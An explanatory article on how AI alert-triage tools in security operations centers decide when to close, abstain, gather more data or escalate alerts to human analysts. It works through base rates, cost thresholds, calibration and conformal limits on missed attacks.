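# When AI Triage Tools in Security Operations Should Abstain, Ask for More Data or Escalate to a Human Analyst

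## How alerts are triaged and what an AI tool can do with one

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and systems that monitor an organization's computers for attacks and respond to them. Most of its work starts with an alert, a notice from a detection tool that some recorded activity matches a suspicious pattern. Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or investigate it further. A small staff can face a large volume of alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a team of nine faced about 25,000 network alerts a day between December 2020 and July 2022. Automatic blocking handled a little under half of them.

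Security companies now sell AI tools that examine alerts and close some of them with no person involved. TechInformed reported that Google's agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026. Such a tool needs a way to tell attacks from harmless activity, and rules for when to give a verdict, look for more evidence or pass the alert to a person.

### One alert, from rule to decision

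An employee's account might sign in to the company's email from the office and then, two hours later, from a foreign city. The email service logs each sign-in with the account name, the network address, a location estimated from that address, the internet provider and the operating system. A detection rule compares the two records and raises an alert because nobody could make the journey in two hours.

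The alert goes to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs and alerts and lets analysts search them. At the Illinois center, this is a dashboard made by Splunk that combines network monitoring, system logs, lists of known bad addresses and records from decoy machines. A first-line analyst picks up the alert there. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor: tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats that raised no alert.

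The tier 1 analyst typically follows a runbook, a written procedure for that kind of alert. For a sign-in alert, the analyst might check whether the sign-in passed a second authentication step, whether the account has used this internet provider before, and whether the session went on to create a rule that forwards mail to an outside address. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) turned such procedures into criteria for a group of large language model (LLM) agents, programs in which a language model chooses searches and other tool calls, reads the results and reaches a conclusion. Under their criterion for impossible travel, an alert deserves action if the two sign-ins are more than 500 miles apart and the time between them is too short for the trip.

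Logs contain only some of the information an analyst needs. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* that analysts also weigh what the business needs to protect, who its users are and which regulations apply, and that mainstream tools often cannot supply this context. For example, the Illinois center's users include researchers in other countries, so a foreign sign-in is weak evidence of an attack. Yet seven of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues examined from 2018 to 2022 came in through existing user accounts.

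If the employee had switched on an approved VPN (a service that routes traffic through another location), the analyst closes the alert with a note. If the employee knows nothing about the sign-in, the analyst passes the alert to tier 2, where someone locks the account and works out what the intruder read or changed. This can take a long time; the center's investigations of the 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates took 53 days on average.

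### False positives and benign triggers

Security practitioners call almost any alert that turns out to need no action a false positive. In the narrow sense, a false positive involves no real security event. But the term is also used for what *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) calls benign triggers, where the rule fires correctly on activity that has a legitimate explanation. An organization might, for example, get alerts about a vulnerable version of Java that it knowingly keeps because an old system depends on it. The paper surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, but the analysts interviewed attributed most of these to benign triggers.

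An alert about a login from a foreign country can be a false positive or a correct detection of harmless activity. If the location database places an office's IP address in the wrong country, the alert is a false positive and the data needs correcting. If the employee used an approved VPN, the login did come from a foreign address and the rule worked correctly. Nothing needs fixing, but whoever triages the alert has to know about the VPN.

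That knowledge is often missing, even inside the organization. Yang and colleagues went through the Illinois center's alert categories with two of its analysts and attributed 49% of the alerts from the later period to benign triggers. The largest group, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside firms the center had hired to test its defenses. Other benign triggers were undocumented. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. An AI tool that reads only logs is no more likely to recognize such a scanner than the researchers were before they asked.

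Another 27% of the alerts recorded failed attack attempts by real attackers, mostly network scans. Neither label fits these alerts well, because the activity is malicious but an analyst can usually do nothing useful about it.

### Four outputs, and three reasons to escalate

A triage tool can do four things with the login alert. It can close the alert as harmless, which ends work on it. It can escalate the alert to a human analyst, with or without a verdict. It can gather more data, for instance by searching for earlier sign-ins from the same provider or for other accounts that used the same address, and then choose again among the four. Or it can abstain, giving no verdict because the evidence or its own reliability is insufficient. Abstaining doesn't determine where the alert goes next. The alert normally goes to a person, but the surrounding software has to be set up to send it there.

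Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes the data-gathering option in a commercial product. The agent first looks for clear signs that an alert is harmless and stops if the risk is low. Otherwise it checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and plans further searches to fill any gaps it identifies. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and at most 20 minutes.

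A tool may escalate an alert to an analyst for three different reasons. It may have classified the sign-in as an attack, in which case the analyst has to check that conclusion quickly and contain the damage. It may lack the evidence to tell, so the analyst has to find more, perhaps by phoning the employee. Or policy may require a person to decide, regardless of the tool's conclusion or confidence, for example because the account belongs to the finance director or because the next step would lock someone out. Google, for instance, describes its own products as leaving analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions".

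Software often merges these reasons, sometimes with bad effects. The *CORTEX* system sorts alerts into "actionable" and "non-actionable", and the non-actionable category includes both suspicious but expected behavior and "Undetermined" alerts, which lack sufficient evidence. An organization that closed every non-actionable alert would therefore close those the system had too little evidence to judge. Stellar Cyber handles the same situation more safely in its *Alert Auto Triage* by telling customers to review every alert marked "Inconclusive".

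Merging these outcomes also makes the statistics harder to interpret. If a center records only that an alert was "escalated", it cannot tell from the count alone whether a fall in escalations came from better evidence, a tool that makes decisions with less certainty, or a change in policy.

### Rare attacks and the arithmetic of alerts

Three quantities describe how a triage tool performs. The miss rate is the share of attack-related alerts that the tool closes as harmless. The escalation rate is the share of all alerts that go to analysts. Precision is the share of alerts flagged as attacks that are attack-related. Precision and the escalation rate depend heavily on the base rate, the share of all alerts that are attack-related, as well as on the tool.

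Suppose a center receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them attack-related, and uses a classifier that is right on 99% of each class. Suppose also that it escalates whatever the classifier flags and closes the rest. On an average day the result is:

| | Flagged and escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-related | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

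The miss rate is 1%, or one missed attack every ten days, and the escalation rate is 1.1%. Precision is 9%, since about 10 of the roughly 110 alerts flagged each day are attacks. Catching every attack would barely raise precision, because it would add one correct flag every ten days. Reducing the share of harmless alerts wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to about 50%.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. A tool that closed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than the classifier. CrowdStrike reports over 98% accuracy for its triage agent, measured against its own analysts' decisions, but that figure is hard to interpret without the miss rate and the mix of alerts. The share of closures that prove correct is just as uninformative, because it would be above 99.9% even if the classifier missed half of all attacks.

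Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made the classic version of this argument, about the detection rules that produce alerts in the first place. By Bayes' theorem, with base rate b, detection rate d (one minus the miss rate) and false alarm rate f (the share of harmless events that raise an alarm),

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching 10 records, so that b is 0.00002. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. If it catches every intrusion but its false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The false alarm rate limits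 what a detector can achieve because it is multiplied by the proportion of harmless records, which is close to one, while the detection rate is multiplied by b, which is tiny. Axelsson feared that operators would learn to ignore such alarms. This was an early description of alert fatigue, though his evidence came from studies of power stations and factories.

His figures were assumptions about raw records. A triage tool works on events that a rule has already picked out, but attacks were rare even among these alerts at the Illinois center. Yang and colleagues could link 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 to successful attacks, or about 0.01%. At that base rate, the 99% classifier would have a precision of about 1%.

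Even this number makes successful attacks look more common than they were, because a single incident produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. An intruder entered a database server through an account with no password and used the server to scan and attack other machines. The first alert came at 03:44, just after the break-in, and an analyst recognized the incident at 07:11. The period's two other successful attacks produced 13 alerts between them, fewer than one in a million of all alerts. A base rate measured in alerts therefore depends a good deal on how many alerts each intrusion triggers.

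The base rate also depends on what counts as an attack. If failed attempts count, the base rate at the same center rises from 0.01% to 27%, and almost any classifier will look precise. Yang and colleagues could not explain another 24% of the alerts, which may include attacks that nobody noticed. Their data come from one research institution with an unusually open network and leave out alerts from software on individual computers, so base rates will differ at other centers. Four of the 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022 triggered no relevant network alert, so better triage of network alerts would not have caught them.

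The relevant base rate for a tool is the share of attack-related alerts in its own queue. Stellar Cyber by default analyzes only cases with a severity score of 75 or more, and SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* (2026) describes an agent that starts when an alert is flagged both critical and malicious. If one in ten alerts in such a queue were attack-related, the same 99% classifier would reach a precision of 92%. Attacks that the earlier filter left out would go unhandled unless another person or tool reviewed them.

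### What products of 2026 close, and what they can answer

Products differ most in what they do after judging an alert harmless. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent closes the alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves true positives open for an analyst. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent is generally available for emails that users report as phishing or malware, and in preview for a set of cloud alerts and three kinds of identity alert. Simpler built-in rules run alongside the agent and handle some minor alerts, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (2026).

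Other companies tie closure to a confidence score. In an example workflow from Google's *Agentic Automation*, a false-positive verdict closes the alert only if confidence is high, and the alert goes to an analyst if confidence is low or medium. AgileBlue closes a case with a benign verdict if confidence is 80 or more, after waiting ten minutes in case new alerts arrive. Swimlane's *Operations and Guidance* describes a similar threshold that customers can change, and CrowdStrike also lets customers decide what to close, escalate or route elsewhere. Splunk's more cautious triage agent recommends a verdict but never changes any field, so a person decides every closure.

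The available verdicts vary too. Stellar Cyber offers four: true positive, "Benign (True Positive)" for correctly detected but authorized activity, false positive, and "Inconclusive" for insufficient or conflicting evidence. SentinelOne's third verdict is "Unknown", and AgileBlue's is "Insufficient Information", which sends the case to analysts. Splunk's verdicts include "benign positive" and a catch-all "other".

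Google's agent returns only true or false positive, with a confidence level to show how certain the verdict is. Microsoft's documentation lists the same two verdicts and describes no confidence threshold for closing an alert. Under that design, the tool must call an ambiguous login alert a true or false positive, and if it chooses false positive, the alert closes before an analyst has looked at it.

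## The cost of a missed attack and the cost of an escalation

The organization may lose its email, its money or access to its own files if the tool closes the sign-in alert and an intruder was behind it. If the tool escalates the alert and the employee was just using a VPN, an analyst loses a few minutes. How sure the tool should be before it closes an alert depends on the ratio between these losses.

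### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the alert belongs to a real attack, given everything the tool has seen. Let L be the loss that follows from wrongly closing it, c the cost of a review, and d the chance that the reviewing analyst recognizes a real attack. Closing costs nothing if the activity is harmless and L if it is an attack, so its expected cost is pL. Escalating costs c in every case, and the analyst still misses a real attack with probability 1 − d, so its expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Escalating is cheaper when

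c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p > c / (dL).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a review costs $25, a wrong closure costs $50,000 and analysts recognize 80% of real attacks. Reviewing a real attack then avoids an average loss of $40,000, so the threshold is 25 / 40,000, or 0.0625%, and the tool should escalate any alert with more than a 1 in 1,600 chance of being an attack. If analysts recognize only half of real attacks, the threshold rises to 0.1% because a review prevents less loss on average.

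At these costs, a queue of mostly harmless alerts can still be worth reviewing. In the earlier example, 9% of the alerts that the classifier flagged were attacks. Each review costs $25 and prevents an expected loss of 0.09 × 0.8 × $50,000, or $3,600.

In the same example, one alert in 1,000 was an attack, which is above the threshold before any classifier has run. At those prices, a center that had to treat all 10,000 daily alerts alike would do better to review them all, for $250,000 a day, than to close them all. No center could staff this. The formula assumes that the center can always buy more analyst time at the same price. When analyst time runs out, the tool has to rank alerts instead.

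Commercial settings look loose compared with a threshold of 0.0625%. If AgileBlue's closing score of 80 meant an 80% probability that the case is harmless, p, the probability of an attack, could be as high as 20%. At 20%, closing the case would be cheaper than escalating it only if a missed attack cost less than about $156. Such a score may not be a probability at all, however.

### When the tool should act alone

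Some tools can also contain a suspected attack themselves, for instance by locking the account or cutting a computer off from the network. Let F be the cost of doing this to someone whose activity was legitimate. Assume for now that automatic containment prevents the whole loss and that analysts never contain harmless activity. Containment then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and it is cheaper than escalation when

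p > (F − c) / (F + (1 − d)L).

With F at an invented $20,000 and the other figures as before, this is 19,975 / 30,000, so the tool should act alone above about 67%. The expected costs at four probabilities are:

| Probability of an attack | Close | Escalate | Contain automatically | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 | $26 | $19,998 | Close |
| 1% | $500 | $125 | $19,800 | Escalate |
| 20% | $10,000 | $2,025 | $16,000 | Escalate |
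| 80% | $40,000 | $8,025 | $4,000 | Contain |

Escalation makes sense over a narrower range when analysts are less reliable. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the lower threshold rises to 0.1% and the upper one drops to 44%, because an analyst who overlooks half of all attacks is a poor safeguard against either error.

The upper threshold also depends heavily on F. Suppose the tool only signs the employee out and requires a new login, at a cost of $100 if the employee did nothing wrong. The tool should then act alone above a probability of 0.7%. A cheap action that is easy to undo needs far less evidence than one that stops a business process.

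The lower threshold is sensitive to the assumption that analysts never contain harmless activity. If they contained it in one harmless case per 1,000, each review would carry an extra expected cost of about $20, nearly as much as the review itself, and the threshold would rise from 0.0625% to about 0.11%.

### Chow's rule as a special case

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the classic rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui et al., 2020) states it for two classes, where p is the probability that a case is positive. Every error costs 1, and declining costs a fixed amount c below 0.5. The best policy is to answer "negative" if p is below c, answer "positive" if p is above 1 − c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, the classifier answers only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8.

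The triage model reduces to this rule if both errors cost the same and the analyst makes no mistakes. With L = F = 1 and d = 1, the lower threshold c / (dL) becomes c, and the upper threshold (F − c) / (F + (1 − d)L) becomes 1 − c. If a wrong lockout cost as much as a missed attack, $50,000, and analysts never erred, the tool should escalate every alert with an attack probability between 0.05% and 99.95%.

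Neither condition is realistic in a SOC. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's threshold treats all types of error alike. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proves that deferring to a person is equivalent to abstaining with a fixed penalty if the person's expected loss is the same in every case, as it would be for someone who is always right. An analyst who misses some attacks does not meet this condition, because the expected loss p(1 − d)L grows with p.

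In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm and that escalated attacks are never missed. This gives an escalation threshold of 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%. They tested this threshold on simulated alerts from UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled network traffic. One of their two classifiers missed 27,400 attacks when it escalated at a score of 50%. With corrected probabilities and the 9.1% threshold, it missed 77 attacks, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007.

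A lower threshold always catches more attacks, so the direction of this result follows from the arithmetic. Its size is weak evidence of what would happen in a working SOC, because attacks are far rarer there than in the benchmark and no analysts took part. The 10:1 cost ratio is also an assumption, and probably a very low one, since at $25 per review a missed attack would cost only $250.

### What a review costs

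*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models the cost of using LLMs in SOCs, including the cost of analyst time. Based on US wage statistics, plus benefits and payroll taxes, it estimates that an hour of analyst work costs $59 at tier 1, $78 at tier 2 and $101 at tier 3. It assumes 10 minutes of work for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. Given how the model divides that work between the tiers, a review costs about $11 for a low-severity alert, $34 for a medium one and $83 for a high one. The average is about $23 for the mix of alerts in the paper's example.

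The wages come from official data, but the researchers based the minutes on their own experience, and senior practitioners checked them for plausibility. Casoria and colleagues found no standard way to measure analyst effort. Most industry figures record elapsed time, which includes the hours an alert waits in a queue. Their minutes are also for alerts that turned out to be real, and they include analysis and documentation. Triage alone takes a fifth of the time in their model, so dismissing an obviously harmless alert may cost only a few dollars.

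A second source, *SherAgent* (2026), describes an LLM system used in a working SOC to trace alerts back to the start of an attack. Half of the ten practitioners questioned said it saved them more than ten minutes per investigation, so the manual work must have taken longer than that. All ten checked the system's output as part of their jobs, and they estimated the savings from memory. The system took about three minutes per investigation and cost $0.10 in model fees, far less than any of the estimates for an analyst.

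None of these figures gives d, but the breach at the US retailer Target shows that it can be well below 1. Wei and colleagues cite the breach as a case where security products raised alerts that were lost among the noise. The chance of recognition also tends to fall as analysts' workload grows, so both c and d depend on how much the tool escalates.

### What a missed attack costs

The most quoted number is the average cost of a data breach, which reached a record $4.99 million worldwide in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), 12% more than the year before. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the fieldwork, and IBM sponsors and analyzes it. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), the study covered 602 organizations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the average for US companies was $11.5 million.

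L should include only the extra loss that results from closing the alert in question. The study's figure of $4.99 million is too high because it covers only serious breaches, the smallest of which exposed 2,590 records in the 2026 sample. Many intrusions never get that far, because the attacker fails, gives up or sets off another alert that someone acts on. Some of the cost would also arise even if the analyst recognized the attack at once, since data may already be gone by the time of the first alert. Using $4.99 million as L would lower the escalation threshold to about 1 in 160,000, and hardly any alert would be safe to close.

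If 1% of wrongly closed alerts led to a breach of average cost that a review would have prevented, L would be about $50,000, the amount in the worked example. Both numbers are invented. An organization could estimate its own percentage by reviewing past incidents to see which alerts its analysts had closed and what happened next.

The average is also rough. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), researchers interviewed people at each breached organization, who estimated costs by category. They excluded very small and very large breaches. IBM warns that margins of error can't be calculated for the results because the sample was not random.

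Leaving out the largest breaches lowers the average a great deal, because a few huge losses make up much of the total. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an analysis by Romanosky of more than 12,000 incidents with an average cost of $6 million and a median of $170,000. L is an expected loss, so it must be based on the average. A center that used the median would set its threshold about 35 times too high. Medians also vary widely. The Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses public records of incidents and losses from 2008 to 2024 and puts the median at almost $3 million, after a 15-fold rise.

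Even the average loss may not be stable. In many models of extreme losses, the chance that a loss exceeds x falls roughly in proportion to x to the power −α, where α is the tail index. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. When α is 0.65, losses ten times as large are only about 4.5 times as rare, so the biggest losses contribute most to the average. When α is 1 or less, the average of the fitted distribution is infinite.

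An infinite L would put the threshold at zero and send every alert to a person. Real losses have a ceiling, if only because a company can go bankrupt, but then the average depends mainly on where that ceiling is, and past data give little indication of where that is. Similarly, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) argues that too few events have hit many companies at once to test whether the losses from such events follow such a law. Someone therefore has to judge how bad a case the organization wants to plan for, and the tool's vendor is poorly placed to make that judgment about risk.

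Casoria and colleagues ask how many serious errors automation could make before the losses exceed the savings, rather than choosing a threshold. They took the average US breach cost from IBM's 2025 report, $10.22 million, as the cost of an undetected error that an attacker exploits. In their most favorable case, where an accurate model works with no human review, the savings cover the losses only if such breaches happen less than about once in seven years. At their example center, about 208 alerts a day need an analyst, so the limit is roughly one breach per half a million alerts handled. This limit depends heavily on the assumed breach cost, but an ordinary accuracy test on a few hundred alerts is far too small to show that a model meets it.

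### Delay and wrong containment

The formula so far assumes that a correct review prevents the whole loss, but an attacker keeps working while the alert waits. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days. In IBM's 2026 study, organizations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*). The 183-day average is so much longer than the 14-day median partly because a few very long cases raise an average far more than a median, and partly because the two sources cover different organizations.

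Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million in IBM's data, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Delay may not explain the whole $1.33 million gap, because large and complicated breaches probably take longer to find and would cost more even if they were found quickly.

Even a few minutes' delay in triage may matter, because groups that specialize in breaking in often pass their access to others, who steal data or deploy ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. No human review is that fast, but the second group still needs time to do damage, so a prompt review can help. Kutscher advises treating routine malware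 alerts as urgent signs of a second intrusion.

The model can account for delay if d is the share of the loss that a review is expected to prevent. If analysts recognize 80% of attacks but act after a quarter of the damage is done, d is 0.6. The escalation threshold then rises slightly to 0.083%, and the threshold for automatic containment falls from 67% to 50%. Slow review therefore strengthens the case for letting the tool act first, if the tool acts fast enough to prevent the whole loss.

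The cost of wrong containment is the least known quantity, and there appears to be no published measurement of it. Casoria and colleagues leave containment out of their model because the work varies by site, involves teams outside the SOC and can take weeks. Locking one employee out for an hour costs perhaps an hour's pay, whereas isolating a payment server can stop sales. A single figure such as $20,000 is therefore useful only for illustration, but a center can estimate F for its own systems from records of past outages.

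### Several alerts from one intrusion

An attacker who signs in with a stolen password may later create a forwarding rule, download many files and try other accounts, and each step can raise an alert. Suppose a tool wrongly closes 40% of attack-related alerts and an intrusion raises five. If the errors were independent, the tool would close all five with probability 0.4^5, or about 1%. A mediocre tool would then be good enough, and any single wrong closure would matter little.

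A triage tool's errors on the same intrusion are rarely independent, because the alerts share an account, a set of logs and often an innocent-looking explanation. Suppose each intrusion raises five alerts. In 20% of intrusions, the tool accepts a false explanation, such as an approved VPN, and closes all five. In the other 80%, it misses each alert independently with a probability of 25%. The tool then misses 40% of alerts overall, and it misses all five in about 20% of intrusions. If its errors were independent, the same 40% miss rate would lead it to miss all five in about 1% of intrusions.

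This also changes L. Suppose an unstopped intrusion costs $5 million and any later escalation would stop it in time. Once the tool has wrongly closed the first alert, the chance that it also closes the other four is 2.6% if errors are independent and about 50% in the correlated case. The expected loss from the first closure is therefore about $128,000 with independent errors and $2.5 million with correlated ones, even though the miss rate per alert is the same.

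*SherAgent* is a real example of shared failure, although it traces attacks to their source rather than closing alerts. Expired logs caused 61.8% of its incorrect results. On some days, attackers' repeated activity produced many alerts whose earliest related events were already past the retention limit, and the system failed on them together. More alerts did not improve its chances, because the same records were missing each time. AI agents that rely on the same model or data can similarly share errors.

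The number of alerts also varies between intrusions, as it did at the Illinois center. When an intrusion produces only a few alerts, wrongly closing one may greatly reduce the chance of catching the intrusion.

### Different losses for different assets

Losses also depend on the size of the company. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), which covers insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 56 of 235 (24%) from larger companies. The data leave out uninsured organizations and incidents too small to report, but a gap this wide suggests that a vendor's default threshold cannot suit both groups.

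The threshold also varies within one organization. With c at $25 and d at 0.8, the escalation threshold is 0.625% for a test laptop with an L of $5,000 and 0.000625% for a payroll server with an L of $5 million. A tool that applies a single threshold to both will either send analysts too many alerts from the laptop or close too many from the server.

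## Whether a tool's confidence can be trusted

Every threshold so far applies to p, the probability that an alert belongs to a real attack. No tool can observe p, so a classifier or language model produces a score to estimate it. An escalation threshold of 0.0625% works only if that score is accurate down to such small values. A score can rank alerts correctly and still be far off as a probability.

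### Coverage and selective risk

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies when a model should decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, described its central trade-off: a model that answers fewer cases can be more accurate on the ones it does answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to neural networks. They combine a predictor f, which gives a verdict on case x, with a confidence score κ(x) and a threshold θ. The tool gives its verdict if κ(x) is at least θ and abstains otherwise. If g(x) is 1 when the tool answers and 0 when it abstains, then

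coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where y is the correct answer, E is the average over all cases, and the loss is usually 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. A tool that gives verdicts on 8,000 of 10,000 alerts and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 0.5%.

Each threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting the pairs gives a risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical. The right-hand end shows the error rate when the tool answers everything. If the score is useful, the curve falls as coverage shrinks, because the tool abstains on its likely mistakes first. A flat curve means the score carries no information about errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a classifier of small photographs that was wrong on about 6.5% of them. Its error rate fell to 1.5% when it answered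 85% of cases, and to 0.9% when it answered 79%. A perfect score would have ranked every error below every correct answer, reaching zero risk at 93.5% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this perfect ordering as the bound for judging real curves.

The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling or squaring every score leaves it unchanged, so a good curve is no evidence that a score of 80 means 80%.

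*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two usual ways to pick a point on the curve. One is to cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, and the other is to set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. A SOC with a fixed number of analysts is close to the second case, since they have to handle every alert the tool does not answer.

### A low error rate can hide every missed attack

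Selective risk shares the weakness of overall accuracy: it hardly reflects missed attacks when attacks are rare. Take again the center with 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them attack-related, and three imaginary tools:

| Tool | Coverage | Selective risk | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 100% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Closes 8,000 alerts, including 1 attack, and abstains on the rest | 80% | 0.0125% | 10% |
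| Closes 8,000 harmless alerts, flags 100 as attacks, including all 10 real ones, and abstains on the rest | 81% | 1.1% | 0% |

The tool that misses nothing has the highest selective risk, because 90 of its 8,100 verdicts (1.1%) are false alarms. A manager who capped selective risk at 1% would reject it and accept the tool that closes everything.

Assigning a much larger loss to a missed attack than to a false alarm would correct the ranking, but the size of that loss is uncertain, as the breach figures showed. It is safer to set a separate limit on the miss rate, which is the tool's error rate on attack-related alerts alone. The center can then compare the tools that meet this limit by how many alerts they leave for analysts.

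### Calibration and how to repair it

A tool's scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 alerts with a score of 20% turn out to be attacks. Many classifiers are not calibrated after training. The usual fix is to correct the scores without changing the classifier, by fitting the correction on labelled alerts that were not used to train it. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters that turns raw scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data. Both methods keep the alerts in the same order, apart from ties, so neither can improve the ranking much.

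Isotonic regression has a weakness when attacks are rare. If no attack in the labelled data scored below some value, it assigns every alert below that value an attack probability of exactly zero. The zero means only that the sample contained no such attack, but a tool that used that probability would close the alert however valuable the server was.

The standard measure of calibration also works badly here. Expected calibration error sorts cases into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. With one attack per 1,000 alerts, nearly all of a calibrated tool's scores fall in the bin from 0% to 10%. The measure then cannot distinguish a tool that scores some alerts at 0.01% and others at 5% from one that gives every alert the same score, even though the cost threshold lies in that range. Checking calibration directly in that range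 takes a lot of data. Among 16,000 alerts with a true probability of 0.0625%, about ten are attacks, but chance could easily make it seven or 13.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that are attacks. Suppose a developer calibrates a tool on a benchmark where half the alerts are attacks, and the tool gives an alert a 99% chance of being an attack. At a center where one alert in 1,000 is an attack, an alert with the same score has only about a 9% chance. This figure comes from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the score's odds of 99 to 1 by the ratio of the center's base-rate odds to the benchmark's. The correction is simple if the center knows its base rate and its attacks look like those in the benchmark.

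In their January 2026 simulation, Chowdhury and Tanvir applied Platt scaling to a logistic regression model and isotonic regression to a random forest. To test how displaying confidence affects triage, they compared three imagined interfaces. The first shows only a label, and the simulated analyst escalates at a raw score of 50%. The second shows the raw confidence, and the analyst is assumed to escalate only at 70%. The third shows calibrated confidence and recommends escalation at the cost-based threshold of 9.1% described earlier.

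With logistic regression, the simulated analysts missed 23,693 attacks with the label alone, 32,490 with raw confidence and 2,286 with the calibrated display. With the random forest, raw confidence increased misses by only 0.4% and lowered the total weighted cost by about 1% compared with the label alone. So even in the simulation, raw confidence did harm with only one of the two models.

Each simulated "analyst" is a fixed threshold that Chowdhury and Tanvir chose for that interface, so the simulation cannot show how people react to a confidence display. The last interface also changes both the calibration and the threshold, so the contribution of each is unknown. Its safety rule escalates uncertain alerts with a calibrated probability between 45% and 55%, but these already exceed the 9.1% threshold for escalation. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study to test the idea with 25 students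 and 15 practitioners.

### Setting a limit on missed attacks

Conformal prediction offers a way to limit the miss rate without calibrated probabilities. It needs only a score that tends to be higher for attacks, and a set of past attack alerts that the tool did not train on. For a limit of 5% and 199 past attacks, the procedure is:

1. Score the 199 attack alerts with the tool and sort them from lowest to highest.
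2. Multiply the limit by the number of past attacks plus one, and round down: 0.05 × 200 = 10.
3. Take the 10th lowest attack score as the threshold.
4. Close a new alert only if it scores below the threshold, and escalate it otherwise.

If the next attack alert comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to hold any position in the ranking of the 200 alerts, including the new one. The tool closes it only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

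A stricter limit needs more past attacks. A 1% limit needs at least 99, and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999. With a 1% limit and 99 past attacks, the product in step 2 is 1, so the tool may close only alerts that score below every past attack. With 98, the product rounds down to zero and the tool can't close anything.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, used the same "plus one" rule to limit wrong attributions of attacks to techniques. The rule makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution or the quality of the model. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the calibration set contains normal cases and the limit applies to false alarms. A bad score does not break the guarantee in either version, but it makes the tool less useful. At a 5% miss limit, a tool that cannot tell attacks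 from harmless alerts can close only about 5% of the harmless ones.

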